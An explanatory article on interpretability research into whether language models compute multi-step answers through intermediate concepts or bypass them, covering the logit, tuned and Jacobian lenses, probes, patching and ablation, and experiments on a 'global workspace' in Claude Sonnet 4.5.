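# Which Tasks Language Models Solve Without Integrating Intermediate Results

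## How a language model computes an answer, and what skipping a step means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Sometimes the next word depends on a fact that the text doesn't state. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would first identify the animal as a spider and then remember that a spider has eight legs. A model can take the same two steps, a process called integration, by forming "spider" in one part of the network and using it in a later part to produce "8". It can also take a bypass, which for now roughly means reaching an answer without such an intermediate result. For example, it might produce "8" because its training text linked webs and legs to the number eight often enough.

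The model outputs "8" whether it integrates the intermediate result or bypasses it, so researchers can't tell which happened by grading answers and have to look inside the network. The difference matters in practice because people now monitor and steer models through their intermediate results, and these methods can't monitor or steer an answer that the model computed without using one.

### One prompt, one forward pass

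The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the start, the stream at "is", the last word of the spider prompt, holds little more than the identity of that word, but by the end it has to hold the prediction.

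Each layer makes two additions. An attention block moves information between positions, so the stream at "is" can pick up material from "legs" and "webs" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic. If h is the stream that enters a layer, then

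h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where Norm rescales the vector. Nothing overwrites the stream; a layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its opposite. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One trip from the first layer to the last is a forward pass, and it yields one token.

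At any one position, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. To look up how many legs a spider has, the model must therefore have formed "spider" in an earlier layer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to work this way on the spider prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "spider" was readable in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the model's top prediction from "8" to "6".

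### Steps inside the pass and steps on the page

A model can also write its steps down, which is called chain of thought. If it first produces "The animal is a spider", those words become part of the prompt, and the model can use them in every later forward pass. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this explicit reasoning, as opposed to the implicit reasoning that takes place within hidden activity.

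The distinction matters because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a standard model of constant depth cannot solve problems that require more sequential steps as the input grows. Generating more tokens raises the limit because the model runs another full pass for each one.

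Two steps should fit easily within that limit, but a model does not necessarily learn to perform them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which a model must work out a person's birth year from that of someone else born in the same year, without naming the second person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version without background text. On the two-step version, models began to beat random guessing only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed that advantage. Production models do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a nearly perfect score on a controlled set of two-step questions that it answers without writing anything first.

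A model can also combine the two kinds of work. One that takes two steps per written sentence could reason twice as deeply as one that takes a single step, if their chains of thought are the same length.

### Reading a middle layer

The simplest way to look for "spider" is to decode a middle layer as if it were the last. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, does this by applying the unembedding to the stream at that layer, producing a ranked list of tokens. On GPT-2, the lists tended to progress through the layers from nonsense to words of roughly the right type, then to good guesses that the later layers refined. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

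In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from the logit lens on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They note that a feature may be represented differently in different layers. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, using the model's final output as the target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a lens trained this way tends to skip ahead to the answer, which makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens as an alternative, which identifies from a middle layer the words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

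To use a linear probe, researchers choose a property in advance, such as whether the animal is a spider, and train a simple linear classifier to recover it from the stream. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up.

**A probe can recover information that the model does not use.** *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) demonstrates this with tiny two-layer models trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A model could choose the next bracket by tracking the depth of nesting, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the string ([{}]). A probe did recover depth, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but erasing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. The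 models relied on a single attention link from each closing bracket back to its partner. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

Even here, the line between used and unused information is not perfectly sharp, since further tests suggested that the attention block uses depth when it computes where to attend. These models are also tiny, but a full-sized model shows the same gap between the information that can be recovered from it and the information it uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered a concept's broader category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, an open model, but shifting the activations along the relevant directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

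A probe can also miss activity that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes middle-layer activity, in image models trained to count objects, that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it. It also describes final-layer activity that a probe read easily but that had no effect on the count. Lenses and probes are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about intermediate results, but confirming a hypothesis requires an intervention.

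### Changing the activity and watching the answer

Patching copies part of the activity from one run into another. Suppose a model has processed the spider prompt and a prompt about how many legs the animal that makes honey has, whose answer is 6. A researcher copies the residual stream at one layer and position from the spider run into the honey run, then lets the forward pass continue. If the answer changes to 8, the activity at that location carried enough information to determine the answer. Swapping is narrower. It replaces one concept with another, such as "spider" with "ant", and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Ablation removes a component or direction to see what the model can no longer do.

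The direction of a patch determines what it shows. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), illustrate this with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". Restoring one neuron in an otherwise corrupted run was enough to bring the behavior back, but corrupting parts of a clean run showed that the model also needed an attention head and the embeddings of the two words. The first test alone would have missed most of the circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this to published claims, noting that a successful patch identifies one sufficient way to control the behavior and that other pathways may work equally well. The spider-to-ant swap therefore shows that "spider" can steer the answer, but it does not rule out a direct link from webs to eight operating at the same time.

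Much of the evidence for bypasses consists of null results, which are even harder to interpret. A swap may leave the answer unchanged because the model does not use the concept, or because it represents the concept along a direction that the swap missed. Ablation has an additional problem. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that after one layer of attention heads was disabled, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Ablation can therefore make a component look unused when the model normally relies on it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) suggests that this problem is limited, because the repair is usually partial and components differ so much in importance that the most important ones tend to stand out anyway.

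The result also depends on how researchers remove a direction. Setting it to zero is a different intervention from setting it to its average over a dataset, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places the two at different points on a single scale of strength. A single test is therefore not enough evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several results that agree: the behavior returns when researchers patch the circuit in and disappears when they ablate it, a simpler circuit can replace the original, and all of this holds on examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

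### Taking out whole layers

A coarser experiment is to skip an entire layer, so that the residual stream passes through it unchanged. Csordás and colleagues do this to map which layers build on which, by checking which later layers then change what they add to the stream. More often, researchers check only whether the model can still do the task.

The measured effect of removing layers can depend on how researchers score the model's answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. When they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt its performance.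 Since both results came from the same exam, a claim like "this task needs only the shallow layers" may reflect the scoring method more than the task.

Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B impairs the model's arithmetic, not just its ability to write out an answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. It scored only the first token of each answer, so that bad writing after that token could not affect the score, and still found large drops. This method can't identify what the model lost, because a layer does many jobs at once. Removing it may destroy an intermediate result or only something that the intermediate result depended on.

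### Three meanings of "bypass"

These methods measure different things, and the word "bypass" has come to cover three of them.

A language model can compute an answer outside its workspace, the small part of its activity that the Jacobian lens reads and that the model can report and reason with. An answer bypasses the workspace if swapping or removing the relevant content there doesn't change the answer. The model may still integrate intermediate results elsewhere. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced the chain of intermediate results that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to determine where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model adds up token lengths to get a character count, attention heads use the count to estimate the distance to the edge, and that estimate determines the line break. Yet in the later experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing every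 count in the forties with one in the sixties inside the workspace didn't move the line break. The two studies used different Claude models, so the mechanism may not be the same, but their findings are compatible.

A model can answer a two-step question by a compositional route or a direct one. The compositional route passes through the bridge, the unstated fact in the middle, such as "spider". The direct route is a learned link from question to answer. A model can use both at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and finding both a path through "Texas" and a shortcut. A direct answer can also use the workspace. "The capital of France is" has no bridge, but when researchers swapped France for China in the workspace of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model named China's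 capital.

Finally, an answer can settle in few layers, meaning that it becomes readable early or that later layers don't affect it. This doesn't show whether the model skipped a step. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories. For example, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In some of the larger models, correct answers to two-link stories like this one began to emerge several layers before answers to longer ones, even though the model still has to combine the two relations.

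### The claim under test

The popular summary of this research is that easy tasks use shallow layers and compositional tasks use deep ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called "complexity-driven depth use", in which easier tasks finish in earlier layers and harder ones finish in later layers. Song and colleagues likewise place knowledge and retrieval in the shallow layers and find that reasoning relies on the deep ones. One might also infer that the easy, shallow tasks are the ones that skip the bridge and stay out of the workspace.

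Two findings give some reason to doubt this summary. When Gupta and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to label the sentiment of a text, one of their simplest tasks, the readout on average favored "positive" all the way to the last layer. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that questions with more steps use more layers. The summary is best treated as a hypothesis with three parts that each need their own evidence: that easy tasks leave the workspace unused, that they take a direct route, and that they settle early.

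## The Jacobian lens and the workspace it finds

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, defines the workspace discussed here. The researchers took the idea from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialized processes at once. They take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. They began by looking for activity that Claude could put into words, then tested what else that activity does.

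### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector to the residual stream at one layer and position. Later layers carry the change forward and attention can spread it, so it may alter the final-layer stream at that position and every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final stream changes with one coordinate of the earlier stream.

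A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept with the use the model is making of it. In the spider prompt, a small push toward "spider" makes "8" more likely, because the model is about to give a number of legs. In a story about an old house, the same push might make "cobwebs" more likely. Over many texts these particular effects mostly wash out, and what remains is that the model becomes more likely to produce the word "spider" itself, now or later. The Jacobian lens isolates this shared effect by averaging:

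J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the position where its effect shows up. The researchers used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining text. This gives one square matrix per layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

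To read a middle layer, they apply the matrix in place of all the layers that remain, then convert the result into word probabilities as the model normally would:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix. Sorting the output gives a list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, on average across contexts. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the averaging the "conceptual heart of the method" because it separates content that the model is ready to report from content that happens to leak into one output. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory.

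One of Anthropic's experiments shows the difference between a word the model could output and a word it is about to output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of text.

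Counting effects on later positions matters a great deal. Nanda (2026), who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up "basketball" as soon as they reach "Jordan", but it is unlikely to be the next word at that point, so a lens that considers only the next word can easily miss it. Nanda also points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the present position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

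The later positions don't contribute equally, however. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a change at each position affects each later one, and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs are close together. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. When the researchers built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, it recovered intermediate concepts better.

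### Why the other lenses miss intermediate steps

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it does not correct for the remaining layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two lenses agree at the last layer, where no layers remain. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) emphasizes that the J-lens comes from the model's own response to small changes. It is not trained to predict anything, unlike the tuned lens, which learns from the model's final output.

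The three lenses gave different readouts on a two-step prompt whose intermediate result was "Mars" and whose answer was "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onward, so someone relying on it might conclude that the model reached the answer without first working out "Mars".

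*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions. On those questions, ablating the J-lens directions changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating directions from the other lenses. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage at this task came almost entirely from a constant it adds regardless of the input.

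Nanda explains why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead by comparing regression with small changes to the network's activity. If "Mars" in the middle of the network usually leads to "red" at the end, a regression from middle to end learns to output "red". A tiny change to the middle activity is too small to trigger the later step from "Mars" to "red", so its effects reflect what the activity contains at that point.

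This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging small changes sometimes gives exactly the same answer as regression. Yan and colleagues derive the condition. Let f(h) be the average final-layer stream at the present and later positions, given the activity h at a middle layer. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

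where Cov stands for covariance. The right-hand side is the slope that an ordinary least-squares regression would find. The J-lens's advantage must therefore depend on activations that aren't Gaussian, on the different target that the tuned lens aims for, or on both. The tuned lens aims at the next-token prediction alone, which makes the second possibility fit well with Nanda's point about later positions.

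### What counts as being in the workspace

Each word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word. These vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. The vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and weighted sums of them can produce almost any activity. If the workspace included every such sum, it would cover almost the whole stream.

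The researchers therefore allow only short sums with no subtraction. An activity pattern lies in the workspace, which they call the J-space, if it has the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0 and k at most about 25

where the v's are lens vectors. Imagine a flat plane with three lens vectors pointing east, north and northeast. If k were 1, the workspace would consist of three rays leaving the origin. A point to the north-northeast would lie outside it, even though a mixture of north and northeast reaches that point easily.

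A model's activity almost never lies exactly in the workspace, so an algorithm searches for the sum of a few lens vectors that comes closest to it. That sum is the workspace part, and the remainder is everything else the model is representing. The split is approximate. Lens vectors overlap, so several sums may fit almost equally well, and the algorithm can choose one that is close but incorrect while a concept is still forming.

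The workspace part of the model's activity is small, but it strongly affects what the model reports. The researchers recorded Claude's activity as it prepared to talk about a given concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a workspace part and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the workspace part of its choice with that of an alternative put the alternative among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

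The definition also gives lens vectors only to concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. A readout can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model relates them. Nanda regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to a model's real working memory and expects the noise to cause more trouble when researchers change activity than when they read it.

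### Swapping two concepts

A swap takes the amount of one concept in the stream and exchanges it with the amount of another. Let v_s be the lens vector of the source concept, such as "spider", and v_t that of the target, such as "ant". Put the two side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The calculation is

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds how much of each vector the stream contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts.

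A stream with three dimensions is enough to see how this works. Let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 5). Only v_t reaches into the second dimension, so its amount must be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. That contributes 0.3 to the first dimension, leaving 2 for v_s. The stream thus contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the exchange it contains 0.5 and 2:

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1.7, 1.6, 5)

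The third number stays at 5 because neither concept uses that dimension. In a real model, a swap likewise changes nothing outside the plane formed by the two lens vectors.

The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors overlap. Projecting h onto each vector separately would give 2.3 for "spider" and 1.7 for "ant". This would count their shared part twice and make "ant" look much more active than it is.

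A swap can fail because of the same arithmetic. If the stream contained 0.5 units of each concept, exchanging them would change nothing, whether or not the model was using "spider". The researchers found that failed swaps were concentrated in cases where the source concept was weak in the lens before the swap. An unchanged answer is therefore better evidence of a bypass when the concept was clearly active beforehand.

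### Three bands of layers

The lens produces a readout at every layer, but only the middle layers behave like a workspace. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the model. When they compared how the lens vectors relate to one another at each layer, the layers fell into three blocks. Four other measures change at roughly the same boundaries.

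| Measure | Before about layer 38 | About layers 38 to 92 | After about layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How sharply the readout favors a few words | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls back toward chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors effectively cover | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

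In the middle band, the readout tends to show a few specific concepts that persist across tokens, while in the last band it mostly shows the next token.

All of these measures come from the J-lens, so the early layers may only appear empty because the lens reads them badly. The researchers leave this possibility open, and later work gives some reason to take it seriously. Yan and colleagues found that in the open model Qwen3-8B, the lens's approximation errors were largest in the early layers, which are furthest from the output. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a modified version, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly.

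A test that doesn't rely on the lens also found a change near layer 38. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of the model's input vectors for two country names. They tried 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied the mixture from entirely one country to entirely the other. At each layer, they measured how close the activity was to what each unmixed name produces.

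In the early layers, the activity changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the mixture crossed a threshold. Even at the mixture that was most ambiguous on average, the activity in individual sentences usually ended up near one of the two countries.

This makes it more likely that the boundary reflects something about the model and not just the lens. It doesn't show that the workspace makes the decision, because activity outside it also settled on one country, only somewhat less sharply and a little later. The transition was also gradual across depth, with most of the sharpening between layers 21 and 42.

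### How much it holds

To estimate the workspace's capacity, the researchers added lens vectors to the sum one at a time until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle band, the count was typically about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent far fewer ideas because, as Dehaene and colleagues point out, several words can describe different aspects of the same object or scene. Anthropic's tests with lists of 80 words support this. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any given comma contained only about six of the words the model had read, counting every workspace layer, and one or two at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared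 after the model had read the first few items, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have been representing the category, which the lens could display only as animal names. When the list switched from animals to colors, a single color word pushed most of the animals out of the readout.

The model's activity outside the workspace includes a lot of bookkeeping. To examine it, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into a large dictionary of recurring features. After excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, they found that at most about 15% of the features aligned well with a few lens vectors. The poorly aligned ones included a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation and another for the variable in a loop that counts down. A model needs such details to write correct text but rarely needs to mention them.

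### How its contents reach the rest of the model

Later parts of the model respond unusually strongly to the workspace. The researchers fed individual lens vectors into the next layer's feed-forward block and compared the size of its output with that for random directions. The ratio was near 1 before the workspace layers, reached about 10 within them, and fell again in the final layers. The ratio for directions that individual feed-forward neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. These figures are approximate because a block normally receives many directions at once, and its response to one can depend on the others.

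Content also has to move between positions. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, move it. The researchers looked for heads that amplify lens vectors and copy them faithfully, so that "spider" arrives as "spider". They selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers and called them broadcast heads. To find out what these heads contribute, they set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

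Removing the broadcast heads changed the workspace considerably. On ordinary text, at the layers where the effect was greatest, 67% of the original top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after the random removals.

Removing the broadcast heads displaced about a third of the top readouts at the worst-affected layers, but it changed the model's predictions much less. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% after removing random heads.

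The effect was much larger when the model had to report on its own activity. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added the lens vector for a concept while it was reading the user's message. The model named the concept in 54% of trials normally and in 9% without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads didn't reduce the rate. The large drop makes sense because the concept was present at the user's words and the model needed it later, when writing its answer, and the broadcast heads carry such content.

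Most next-token predictions in ordinary text therefore don't depend on the workspace content that these heads carry. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, goes further and concludes that the workspace plays no part in most of what a model does. The finding here is narrower because removing the broadcast heads left most of the readout in place, and the model can also form a concept at a later position instead of copying it from an earlier one. The low average may also hide a few positions where the workspace matters a lot. Many tokens in ordinary text are the second half of a word or the only preposition that fits, and a model could get nearly all of those right while losing track of what the passage is about.

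## The same fact used in different tasks

Ordinary text mixes tasks that need very different information, so averaging over it can't show when the workspace matters. A more controlled experiment keeps the information the same and changes only what the model has to do with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

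### A passage in Spanish

The researchers took short prose passages that never named the language they were written in, though it was obvious. They gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each task, they replaced the lens vector of the true language with that of another, but only at the tokens of the question. For one Spanish passage, they replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

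| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The reported language and the answers that depended on it changed on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection barely changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four kinds of task. Someone reading the workspace would see "Spanish" while the model wrote the next sentence and might wrongly assume the model was using it to choose its words.

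The changed report is the least surprising result. Lens vectors promote particular words, so swapping "Spanish" for "French" should change the answer when the answer is the name of the language. The currency question is better evidence, because the model still has to get from "French" to "Franc".

The unchanged continuation is harder to interpret. The swap covered only the question, so the passage kept its original activity, and attention could carry the language forward from there. The model could have named the language the same way, but its answer followed the swapped question tokens, so the tasks get their information from different places. The continuation could still have relied on workspace content at the passage tokens. Testing that would require a swap there too.

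The separation between tasks may also depend on the model. *JLence*, a small reproduction of the method on open models, reports that a Spanish-to-French swap in Gemma-2-9b changed the language the model named, but also made it continue the text in fluent French.

### Counting characters

A model has to track line length to break lines correctly in fixed-width text, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage of several lines and was asked either to continue it, to say how many characters a line contained, or to give the first letter of that number written as a word.

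When the model continued one such passage, it broke the line at about the right column, although no number appeared among the top three readouts at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the count, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model didn't have to write one.

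The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, this time at every position. The reported count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter changed from F to S, but the line break stayed where it was. Results were similar across eleven passages. Without the swap, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

The new count was 65, not 66, which suggests that the swap moved the model into the right range without setting an exact value. The workspace's own count also seems approximate. In a related test, the researchers told the model to count characters silently as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

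This experiment avoids the main weakness of the language test, because the swap covered the passage as well as the question. But the readout contained no numbers during the continuation, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. Even if it had contained numbers, the swap might not have moved the line break. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares its position in the line with the line's width, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, then raising both from the forties to the sixties leaves the remaining space the same.

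The empty readout is therefore the best evidence that line breaks bypass the workspace. An empty readout can mean that the lens can't read the relevant information, but here the same lens showed the count when a question required it. The model also clearly had some estimate of the length in both cases, since it broke the line correctly.

### Labels that appear on request

To continue a story in the past tense, a model has to be sensitive to tense, but it doesn't need the word "past". The researchers tested whether such labels enter the workspace anyway. They gave the model the same passage after a request either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. They looked for the property's name among the top ten readouts at each token of the passage.

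In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model had to predict the word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When it had to name the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared at three positions. Similarly, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. In the paper's four other examples, on British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone, the label appeared at few or no positions when the model was predicting a word and at several when it was naming the property. The predicted words always fit the property, as when the model continued the passage in British spelling with "colour".

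These six examples show that the question affects which labels enter the workspace. The researchers didn't swap or remove the labels, so the examples don't show whether the model relied on them to answer.

A question might also change the model's representation of the whole text, and the new label would then be only one sign of a broader change. To check for this, the researchers showed the model short texts and told it to imagine that JavaScript code was written in Python, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. They used 24 examples of each kind.

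They took two measurements at the tokens of the original text. One was how strongly the label, such as "python", appeared in the lens. The other was the output of a linear probe built from the average difference between real examples with and without the property, such as Python code and other code. They removed the probe's workspace component so that the two measurements wouldn't simply track each other.

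Instructing the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's label by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

The model can therefore add "python" to its workspace without representing the JavaScript as Python everywhere else. The probe might still miss subtler changes outside the workspace. A probe built from real code may respond partly to the different tokens in Python and JavaScript. An instruction to imagine doesn't change the tokens, so that part of the probe's output would stay the same however the model followed the instruction.

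Another study suggests that the format of information can determine what a model can report. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in a different format afterward. When the researchers asked the model about this information directly, it could access only the format for the current person.

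### Naming a country and avoiding it

In another experiment, the model read sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. One suggested France by describing a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and an iron tower to climb. The researchers asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe. They removed the lens vector for "France" from either the early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the way through the model) or the late ones (75% to 92%).

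Dehaene and colleagues had suggested this kind of test. It adapts a method that the psychologist L. L. Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate automatic from intentional uses of memory. A hint can bring a word to mind automatically, but a person needs deliberate control to avoid saying it.

Removing the concept from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the early layers barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say the country it was supposed to avoid. Disturbing another concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect, so general damage alone doesn't explain the increase.

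The test used 63 items that the model normally handled well. On each, the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when the task was to name it and at most 15% when the task was to avoid it. The fivefold increase therefore started from a low rate, and the model may still have avoided the concept most of the time.

Timing could explain why the ablation impaired only avoidance. To avoid France, the model has to identify it early enough to choose something else, but it can still name France by working out the country again in later layers, after the ablation has ended. This is only one possible explanation, since the experiment didn't trace the steps in between.

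Naming still depended on the late workspace layers, so the result doesn't make it an automatic task. But the result does show that testing only a few layers can give a misleading answer about whether a task needs the workspace. In the late layers, content can also be hard to tell apart from preparation to say the next word, so removing "France" there may only stop the model from saying it. The researchers chose where the workspace ends by looking at their measurements, which they acknowledge was somewhat post hoc.

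### When does a task need the workspace?

The researchers propose that the model needs the workspace when an intermediate result has to reach an arbitrary operation specified in the context, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. The line-length experiment fits this criterion well. A model that writes fixed-width text repeatedly uses the count for the same purpose, so training can build a dedicated mechanism for it. Few texts require the first letter of the count, so the model has to pass the number to an operation specified only in the prompt.

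They also acknowledge that they chose tasks where this distinction was clear. Many tasks of practical interest are harder to classify, and they cannot predict whether a given computation will use the workspace.

The criterion is also partly circular, because the paper suggests that an automatic task in a language model could be defined as one that doesn't depend on the workspace. Under that definition, automatic tasks bypass the workspace whatever the experiments find. Testing the criterion would require classifying a task before seeing the effect of a swap.

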